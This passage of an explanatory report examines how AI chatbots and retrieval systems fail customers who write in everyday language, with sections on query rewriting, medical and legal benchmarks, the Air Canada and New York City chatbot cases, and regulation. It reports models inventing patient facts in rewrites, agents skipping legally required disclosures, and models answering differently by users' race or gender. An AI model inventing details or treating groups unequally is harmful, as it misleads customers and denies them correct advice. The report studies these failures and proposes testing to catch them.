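| In training | The model or the retriever | None | The model does worse on styles missing from its training |

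### A word list for benefits questions

The simplest remedy is a list that pairs everyday phrases with official terms. Sapru made one by hand for the benefits test. When a question contains "food stamps", the system adds the programme's official name to the search. It adds "temporary assistance for needy families" for "welfare" and "child care and development fund" for "daycare".

With the list, BM25 put a correct passage in the top five for 20 of the 25 plain questions (80%), up from 11 (44%). It ranked a correct passage first for 64%, up from 16%.

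Sapru calls the 80% an upper bound because the same process produced both the list and the questions. Someone who has just written a question about "food stamps" will remember to list that term. A real applicant might write "help with groceries", and the list won't help her unless it includes that phrase. In a fairer test, other people would write new questions without seeing the list.

The list costs almost nothing to run, and a legal-aid lawyer can read every entry and correct the bad ones. Its main weakness is that it translates an ambiguous word the same way whatever the customer means. Some people use "welfare" for any kind of public help, and the list would direct all of them to one cash programme. Sapru also warns that a carelessly maintained list could have regional, racial or linguistic blind spots, and recommends building it with people who help applicants.

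### Letting a model rewrite the question

A language model can translate phrases that nobody listed in advance, but it may also replace words that were already right. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) told a small model to rewrite questions before a dense search, keeping the intent, improving clarity and adding context. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

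Rewriting lowered the score by an average of 9.0% on 648 finance questions. With one retriever, 35% of the questions scored lower after rewriting and 19% scored higher. Rewriting raised the score by 5.1% on 50 questions about COVID-19, although a gain that size on so few questions could be luck. It made no difference on a set of scientific claims.

Nearly all the rewrites replaced some words, so their effect depended on whether the new words were closer to those in the documents. Changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19" raised one question's score from 0.32 to 0.87, because most of the documents use the newer name. In a question about whether doing your "homework" on stocks makes sense, the rewriter changed the phrase to "conducting independent research", and the score fell from 1 to 0 because the relevant document contains "doing your homework". Formal terms help only if the documents use them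 too, and a company's help pages may not.

The share of finance questions that got worse fell from 35% to 24% when the rewriter was told to keep technical terms, names and numbers unchanged. Kotte also tried predicting which rewrites would do harm and using the original question in those cases, but this was no better than never rewriting.

Other tests also found that rewriting can hurt. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) used exam questions that already quoted the law closely. It reports that rewriting lowered the share of questions for which BM25 ranked the right provision first from 61.7% to 50.4%, and added about 1.1 seconds per question. In *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025), rewriting helped weaker retrievers but consistently hurt the strongest one. Rewriting may still help when customers ask messy questions. Kotte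 expects it to help most there, but didn't test this.

### Several legal versions of one question

Replacing everyday words with professional terms is not enough for some lay questions. In one Chinese example, someone asks whether they will be punished for eating a protected animal while starving. The question appears to be about wildlife law, but the answer depends on the defence of necessity in criminal law.

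Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalMALR*, built a system for such questions:

1. A planning model chooses one of five ways to rewrite the question, such as using precise legal terms, stating a condition the customer only implied, or splitting the question into parts.
2. The system searches with the new version and adds the results to a shared list.
3. The planner decides whether to try another version. It averages about two searches per question and never needed more than four in the tests.
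4. A larger model, Qwen-Max, ranks the list and keeps the best ten articles of law.

The baseline was a single search that used the customer's own words and a smaller ranking model. On the consultations from *STARD*, the share of relevant articles in the top ten rose from 75.8% with the baseline to 82.0%. On 118 harder questions, about half of them from real users of a legal search service, it rose from 60.3% to 68.4%.

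The larger ranking model probably accounts for much of this gain. When Li and colleagues used Qwen-Max to rank the results of a single search, it found 81.0% of the relevant articles on *STARD* and 63.3% on the harder set. Compared with those scores, rewriting the questions in legal terms added only about 1 point for ordinary questions and 5 for hard ones. These gains are rough estimates, because Qwen-Max ranked 60 articles after the single search and about 14 after the rewrites. The single-search scores may also be mislabelled, because they are nearly identical to those the paper reports for a different retriever.

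Rewriting a question only once seems to be worse than not rewriting it. On what appear to be the harder questions, searches using a single rewrite found 56% of the relevant articles, compared with 60.3% for the original wording. The first rewrite tends to narrow the question, and later rewrites recover articles it missed.

The rewrites also vary between runs. Li and colleagues ran an early version of the system eight times on each question. On average, it found 87% of the relevant articles in the best run and 75% in the worst. They then trained the rewriter to choose better versions more reliably, but some variation remains. Two customers with the same question may therefore get different documents.

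Searching with both the original question and the rewrite is a sensible precaution. *LawCompass* (2026), a Chinese legal research system, does this and merges the two sets of results. The extra search adds little work, and the customer's own words are still used if the rewrite is bad. Another option is to teach the rewriter the company's vocabulary. *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) does so by first training the rewriter on the documents it will search. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 44 seconds. This method should suit a bank whose product names appear nowhere else, though it did little for questions that need several steps of reasoning.

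### Restating a patient's story before answering

When a patient types her whole story into a chatbot, the model may misread it even without a search. *Same Illness, Different Voice* compares several remedies on the retold exam cases. The averages below cover 11 of its 12 models.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
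| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 points |
| Ignore how the patient talks | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 points |
| Both instructions | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 points |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 points |
| Fill in a fixed form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 points |

The two instructions together removed 22% of the accuracy gap between the clinical voice and the patient's voice. Telling the model to ignore the patient's voice did not, on its own, raise accuracy in that voice. It narrowed the gap only because accuracy fell in the clinical voice.

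Rewriting takes two steps. The model first turns the story into a short clinical case. It keeps symptoms, dates, medicines and test results, and drops money worries, family pressure and metaphors. It then answers from that case without seeing the original. This halved the gap and raised accuracy in the patient voices by 3.9 points.

The fixed form, with fields such as "symptoms present" and "medications", narrowed the gap as much as rewriting did, but overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower. The form had no field for home remedies or exposures, and it kept only 72 to 73% of the facts in the patients' stories, compared with 81 to 84% for the rewrites. A better-designed form might be more accurate. Adding a reasoning step and medical calculators to the form lowered accuracy further.

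Rewriting looks best if the aim is to treat patients' and clinical language equally. But step-by-step reasoning was just as accurate on cases in patients' words (58.6%), and it also helped on cases in clinical language. A chatbot for the public should be judged mainly by how many users get the right answer, and the two methods tie on that measure. Many newer models already reason before they answer. The researchers suggest combining the two methods but didn't test this, so it's unclear whether rewriting would add anything for those models.

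Some of the gain from rewriting also came from giving the answering step the exam's original question sentence, which many of the patient stories had reworded. In the 207 cases where both stories already contained that sentence, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 points in the rest.

### Invented details

The rewrites often contained facts that the patient never gave. Among rewrites of the patient voices, 34% gave a numerical age that wasn't in the story, and half of those ages were wrong by eight years or more. An invented vital sign, lab value or dose appeared in 29% of rewrites in the socioeconomic voice and 19% in the cultural voice. Stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" were also common, which is worrying if nobody asked the patient about allergies.

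Rewriting corrected 57% of the answers that had gone from right to wrong in a patient voice, but it also turned 20% of the correct patient-voice answers wrong. The rate of invented information ranged from 5% to 39% across models, and each medically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 1 percentage point. OpenBioLLM 8B, which the averages exclude, mostly failed to produce usable answers from its rewrites, and its accuracy fell by 38 points.

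In banking, an invented detail could easily decide the answer. Suppose a customer writes "I rang you as soon as I could" and this is rewritten as "the consumer gave notice within two business days". The model will then answer that she owes at most $50, which may be false. *Same Illness, Different Voice* recommends keeping the original text visible to the clinician and allowing the rewrite to include only values that appear in the original. A program could enforce part of this by flagging any number in the rewrite that isn't in the customer's message, which would catch "two business days" but miss the allergies.

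### Translating in both directions

Telecoms companies have a similar problem, because customers describe what they see and engineers talk about measurements. *Cross-Domain Query Translation for Network Troubleshooting* (Tran, Jaumard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Concordia University and Ericsson that translates in both directions. It removes private details from the user's question, looks up the user's words in a telecoms vocabulary and sends a technical question to a specialist model. It then translates the reply into plain language, so that "PRB utilization" becomes "network congestion". If the system isn't confident that it has understood the problem, it asks the user for more information.

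On 10,000 synthetic scenarios, the technical versions scored 73.1 out of 100 for covering the necessary details and 13.6 for unsupported additions, where lower is better. A telecoms language model gave these scores, and the researchers plan to involve human experts later. They didn't measure whether translation made diagnoses more accurate.

Translation could lead to a wrong answer if it includes a guess at the cause, because the guess can then look like an expert finding. In the paper's own worked example, a doctor reports that heart-rate data from a patient's wearable device has stopped updating. The privacy step adds that the patient is "post-op", which the doctor never mentioned. The translation step then turns her report into a request to check for one particular configuration fault, and the specialist model diagnoses a fault of that kind. The doctor finally reads that the device itself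 hasn't failed, although nothing in her report ruled out a flat battery.

### Training on how customers write

A company can train its model on the way customers write instead of translating each message. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) studied this at Amazon, where chatbots were often trained on messages to human agents. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate customers' messages on six scales. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to chatbots, but about the same for clarity, useful detail and emotion.

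Zhang and Yu then trained Mistral-7B to match a customer's message to a request on a list. The training data was 13,000 opening messages to human agents. A language model rewrote each one in a terse style ("paris next month. flights hotels?") and in an enriched style with full, polite sentences. They tested the trained model on 1,357 real messages to chatbots.

| Change | Accuracy relative to training on the originals |
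|---|---|
| Train on terse versions only | −2.6% |
| Train on enriched versions only | −1.8% |
| Train on originals, terse and enriched versions together | +2.9% |
| Train on originals, but polish customers' messages before the model reads them | −1.9% |

Training only on terse messages lowered accuracy, even though real customers write tersely to chatbots. Zhang and Yu conclude that variety matters more than matching one style. But the combined set was also three times as large, and neither single-style set included any original messages, so variety may not fully explain the gain. The 2.9% gain is also small. Amazon published only relative changes, but if the original accuracy was 80%, the gain would be about 2.3 percentage points.

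The harm from polishing messages is consistent with the medical result because the two kinds of rewriting made different changes. The medical rewrites cut long stories down to the relevant facts. A short message to Amazon has little to cut, and making it more polite can blur its meaning but not clarify it.

Training the retriever can also improve the search. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Chinese Statute Retrieval*, had a language model write ten questions in everyday words for each article of Chinese law, then trained a retriever on them. The retriever scored 0.544 on *STARD* for finding a correct article in its top ten results, compared with 0.413 without these questions and 0.337 for BM25. Kotte also trained two retrievers on finance questions, which raised their scores by 1.4% and 4.3% on the test where rewriting hurt results.

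Training a retriever adds no delay when a customer asks a question, and it avoids the risk of a rewritten question containing invented facts. But a retriever like Tu and colleagues' stores the law in the model, so the company would have to retrain it whenever a rule changed. Newer general-purpose retrievers may also make special training less valuable. Li and colleagues' single-search comparison system found 75.8% of the relevant *STARD* articles without any legal training, although the two papers' scores aren't directly comparable.

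### When the rewrite picks the wrong term

Rewriting a customer's question with the wrong professional term can make the search less accurate. In one of Kotte's finance questions, a customer asks, "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" (A Roth IRA is a US retirement account with tax advantages.) The rewriter changed this to "How can I rollover stock into my Roth IRA?", and the search score fell from 1 to 0 because the relevant document uses only the word "transfer".

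The new term is also legally wrong if the customer owns the shares in an ordinary investment account. In tax law, a rollover moves savings from one retirement plan to another. The IRS, the US tax agency, requires new IRA contributions to be in money, but may allow people to roll over some kinds of property from another plan. Marotta On Money's *Q&A*, from a financial adviser's website, applies the money requirement to this same case and tells a reader she can't fund her Roth IRA with shares. The rewrite also replaced "Is it possible" with "How can I", which assumes the answer is yes.

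Showing the customer the rewritten question might not expose the mistake, because a customer who doesn't know what "rollover" means may take it as the proper word for what she wants to do. The assistant has to translate its interpretation back into everyday words, such as "I think you want to move shares from another retirement plan, such as one from an old job. Is that right?" A customer with an ordinary investment account can see at once that this is wrong.

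As with the stolen card, the assistant could also show both possibilities with their answers:

| Where are your shares now? | Can you move them into your Roth IRA? |
|---|---|
| In an ordinary investment account | No. You would have to sell them and pay in cash, within the yearly limits. |
| In a retirement plan from a job | Possibly, through a rollover. |

The second answer is consistent with the IRS's *Topic no. 309, Roth IRA contributions*, which allows some rollovers from employers' plans. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to reply in this form, giving up to five interpretations and an answer to each. They rewarded it for covering every valid reading of an ambiguous question and penalised it for inventing extra readings of a clear one.

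Seeing other interpretations of their question can help people notice that it was ambiguous. In a test of *PleaSQLarify* (2026), a tool for asking questions of a database, four of the 12 participants said they hadn't realised their question was ambiguous until the tool showed them the alternatives.

But people don't always correct a mistake they can see. In *Who's That Player?* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 16 people asked spoken questions while watching football in a virtual-reality headset. The system displayed its interpretation of each question, which was sometimes wrong by design. Participants corrected 38% of these errors, and were especially unlikely to when this required precise wording. A bank's customers aren't trying to follow a match, but they may not know the right words either. Two buttons, one for each place the shares could be, would let them correct the assistant without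 knowing what a rollover is.

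## What do these failures mean for companies that put models in front of customers?

A small accuracy gap can produce thousands of wrong answers a year, and many of the customers who receive them will never find out. Suppose a company's model answers one million questions a year, 60% of them in everyday words. A test in professional wording showed an error rate of 10%, but the rate on everyday questions is really 13%. (These numbers are invented.)

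| Wording | Questions | Wrong answers the company expects | Wrong answers customers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 400,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Everyday | 600,000 | 60,000 | 78,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 118,000 |

The company gets 18,000 more wrong answers than its test predicted. It should also worry about the 100,000 predicted errors, since they make up 85% of the total.

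The 18,000 extra wrong answers are a net figure. The invented model from the paired test had the same two error rates, and everyday wording turned 6% of its answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. At those rates, 36,000 customers would get a wrong answer because of their wording, and 18,000 others would get a right answer because of theirs. That test had only 500 pairs, so the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 2,000 to 34,000 extra wrong answers.

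### Visible and silent failures

A plausible wrong answer gives the customer no sign that anything is wrong. If a chatbot replies "Sorry, I didn't understand that" three times, she knows she has no answer and can look for a phone number. But someone who qualifies for food aid and reads that no help exists will probably close the chat and go without. She has no reason to complain, and her short conversation, handled without staff, looks like a success in the agency's records.

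Errors that go unnoticed can also cost more over time. A bank customer who reads that she can report her stolen card "whenever it's convenient" may miss the deadline for capping her liability at $50.

Complaints are therefore a poor measure of accuracy. A company will learn more if its staff check a random sample of conversations, plus a larger share of those in which customers were told they didn't qualify, had no claim or didn't need to do anything.

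### Who is responsible for a chatbot's answer?

In the best-known case, a customer did discover a silent failure. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page on the website, customers could not claim the reduced fare after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the refund within a week, but didn't get it.

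In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything there. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

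The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. That reasoning is relevant to companies that add links to their chatbots' answers and hope customers will catch the mistakes.

Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The decision doesn't make a company liable for every wrong answer, and it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. What counts as reasonable care will vary, but a company that has never tested its chatbot on customers' own questions would probably find it harder to show that it took such care.

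The decision contains no evidence that Moffatt's wording caused the mistake. The Civil Resolution Tribunal had a screenshot of the reply but did not quote the question, and Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used.

### New York City's chatbot for businesses

New York City released a chatbot in the autumn of 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules, as part of its MyCity digital project. Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it gave answers that would have led businesses to break the law. It said they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who use federal housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, despite a 2020 city law against it. It also could not correctly state the minimum wage.

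These failures were also hard to notice. A shop owner who followed the advice might have learned it was wrong only when an inspector or an employee's lawyer got in touch.

The city had thought about this risk. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the city's small business commissioner, as saying of the Air Canada case, "That can't happen to government."

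After the journalists' report, the city improved some answers and apparently limited which questions the chatbot would accept. It also told users not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice, which left business owners with little use for a tool meant to explain the rules. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

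The Markup doesn't attribute the errors to everyday wording, and it doesn't compare different wordings of the same question. A model that hasn't learned the correct minimum wage will get the question wrong however the customer words it.

### What do regulators expect?

Much of the relevant law predates chatbots. In a 2023 report on chatbots in consumer finance, the CFPB warned that they may fail to recognise when a customer is trying to invoke her legal rights. Everyday wording makes this more likely, because few people cite the rule they are relying on. Under Regulation E, a bank must investigate when a customer reports an error, even if she doesn't use the word "error". "There's $200 gone and it wasn't me" could be enough if the bank can identify her and her account, and a chatbot that replied with budgeting tips would then have missed a legal notice.

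Regulation E is binding, and the CFPB's report created no new duties, so a bank's obligations are the same whether or not the agency still stands by the report.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has a broader rule, the Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required financial firms to communicate in ways that help customers understand their products and make good decisions, and to test important communications where appropriate. The rule doesn't mention everyday wording, but a firm whose chatbot can handle only professional terms would have trouble meeting it.

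FCA staff have also run two small pilots with language models, reported in *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025). In the first, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained financial terms simply. FCA staff rated over 90% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5 on every criterion, including accuracy. The best versions lowered the reading age from 14–16 to 9 or 10.

In the second pilot, participants chose a savings account using a question-and-answer page, a chatbot, or both. Those with only the chatbot made worse choices than the other two groups. Many barely used it, but even those who used it a lot were less likely to pick the right account than people with the question-and-answer page. A chatbot can therefore serve customers badly even when its answers are sound.

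The pilot can't show how well a model handles customers' own words, because participants could only pick from preset questions. Ahmed and colleagues mention that models can be quite sensitive to a question's phrasing. They state that the research sets no expectations for firms, but it does suggest that firms should measure what customers do after reading an answer, as well as whether the answer is correct.

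Newer US rules focus on letting customers reach a person. California's governor signed *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026) on 28 September. According to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026), it requires large businesses to disclose that a customer service representative is a chatbot. They must also make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes of a request, or schedule an appointment. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) analyzes an earlier version of the bill and explains that endless automated replies are especially harmful when someone needs help with legal rights, disputed transactions, debts or healthcare.

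New York City proposed a similar rule in October 2026. Failing to clearly disclose automated customer service at the start would be a deceptive trade practice (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*). Businesses would also have to connect customers with a person quickly if the chatbot can't do what they ask (Gold, 2026, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*).

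Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the proposal would require automated systems to avoid irrelevant or incorrect replies, in addition to requiring a route to a person. The rule would cover any company doing business in the city, with fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November.

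A right to speak to a person mainly helps customers who can tell that the model has failed, such as those stuck in a loop. Customers who believe a wrong answer won't ask for a person. New York's ban on incorrect replies could cover these errors, but somebody would still have to notice them.

### Correct answers with the wrong procedure

In regulated businesses, an AI agent can handle a request correctly but leave out something the company must tell the customer. For example, some banks require customers who report an error by phone to confirm it in writing. Regulation E obliges those banks to tell customers this during the call and give them the address. If an agent filed the dispute correctly but left this out, the customer wouldn't know to send the letter and could lose the temporary refund that banks often have to provide during a long investigation.

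Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBENCH*, measured how often this happens. They gave seven models 120 customer service tasks, 20 in each of six fields. In each task, the model talked to a simulated customer and used the company's software, for example to prepare a dispute. The researchers checked whether the final records were correct. They also checked the conversation against rules drawn from regulations, using a program for rules about things like the order of steps and GPT-5.6 Sol for rules about things like misleading promises.

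| Field | Right result | Right result and right procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |
| All six fields | 69.3% | 13.8% |

Four in five runs that got the right result broke at least one procedural rule. Results alone would also be a poor basis for choosing a model. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both got the right result in 77.5% of tasks, but GLM-5.1 did so while following the procedure in 21.7% of tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 13.3%.

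The 13.8% isn't the share of conversations that would be legal, because a single minor breach fails the whole run and some of the rules are the benchmark's own, such as having the customer confirm a draft before the system submits it. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the regulations were turned into tests. The grading model doesn't seem to have been too harsh. The published figures imply that it passed 33 of the 120 conversations that a human expert also reviewed, while the expert passed 27. But Yu and colleagues had used those same conversations to refine the grader, so it may agree less well with experts on new ones.

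The study didn't vary the customers' wording, so its low scores don't show whether register affects accuracy. Newer models may also follow procedures better than the seven tested. A bank should still check separately whether a model follows procedure, because a test that compares answers to everyday and professional wordings would miss the forgotten address in both.

### Who gets the wrong answers?

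Some customers can face a much larger drop in accuracy than the average shows. If everyday wording lowers accuracy by 12 points for a quarter of customers and has no effect for the rest, the average drop is 3 points. In the benefits test, people who didn't know the agency's terms were the most likely to miss the right page, and they may be the ones who need the agency's help most.

The way people write can also reveal who they are. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether models respond to these clues. The researchers added fixed questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Each included the relevant details, so the user's identity should not have affected the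 answer. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered every combination of conversation and question.

Both models gave significantly different answers to different groups. In some fields, they answered more than half the questions differently for Black and white users or for women and men. Llama 3 was more likely to advise Black users than white users to seek medical attention for the same symptoms. The models recommended lower salaries for non-white applicants than for white ones, and higher salaries for women than for men.

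Kearney and colleagues measured whether answers were consistent across groups, not whether they were correct, so their results don't show which groups get more wrong answers. More frequent advice to see a doctor could help people or waste their time, depending on the symptom.

The effects may also be smaller than "more than half the questions" suggests. The researchers picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small nudge can most easily change the answer. Averaged over a whole field, the differences in yes/no answers appear to be around 0.1 or less in log odds, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 53% at most. The earlier conversations differ in topic as well as language, so the models may have been reacting to what people discussed. In the bank complaints, where each rewrite described the same problem, decisions varied with style but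 the gaps between groups were small.

Companies have good reason to break down their results by how customers write, and by age, first language or other characteristics where they lawfully hold that information. But with only 40 questions from one group, a 12-point gap is about five answers and could easily be chance.

### A release test

A company can look for these problems before launch, and can set the conditions for release before it sees the results:

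1. Collect several hundred real questions from chats, emails and phone transcripts, and remove personal details. Keep the spelling mistakes and the irrelevant stories. Have an expert write the answers and the matching professional versions, and test questions with missing facts separately.
2. Put both versions through the whole system several times, including its search, prompt and tools. A test of the model alone would miss a search that can't find "food stamps".
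3. Report accuracy separately for each register and each type of question, and have someone check the procedure as well as the answer.
4. Set a limit on the accuracy gap and a stricter one on harmful flips.
5. Check that customers can reach a person, whatever words they use to ask.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt, the search method or the documents change.

A harmful flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one that could make the customer lose money or a legal right, or damage her health. An overall accuracy gap gives this error the same weight as a mistake about closing time.

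Rare harmful flips are hard to rule out. If a test finds none, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. After 500 questions without a harmful flip, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 3,600 of the 600,000 everyday questions in the example. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 questions without a harmful flip. For the most serious topics, it may be more practical to have the model recognise the subject and either pass the customer to a person or show an expert-approved answer.

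That also helps customers who don't know they need a person. "Can I speak to an agent?" is easy to recognise, but "this isn't right, I never bought that" should reach the fraud team too. The company can test these transfers with a formal and an everyday version of each request. Whoever takes over should see the customer's original words.

Retesting matters because a replacement model with a higher overall score could still do worse on questions in everyday words. The company should also add new test questions regularly. Otherwise, its staff will gradually tune the prompt to the old ones, and the score will no longer be a good measure of how accurately the model answers other questions.

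### Will stronger models make this unnecessary?

Everyday wording barely affected the best models on the common hospital cases, so a company that uses one of them could reasonably suspect that testing for it would find no problems.

The three strong models in the legal test differed widely. Companies also don't always use the strongest model for customer service, because other models cost less per conversation.

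A company can check its own system cheaply with a paired test. Showing that the gap is under 3 points takes about 860 pairs under the assumptions used earlier. Asking both versions of each question three times would produce 5,160 answers and cost about $260 at 5 cents each. Having experts prepare the questions would take 143 hours at ten minutes a pair and cost about $14,300 at $100 an hour. These prices are guesses, and grading the answers would cost extra. Together, the answers and the preparation would cost less than a dollar for each of the 18,000 wrong answers in the example.

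If the test finds no meaningful gap, the company can skip the rewriting step, which adds delays and invented details, and spend the money on handling questions that leave out facts.
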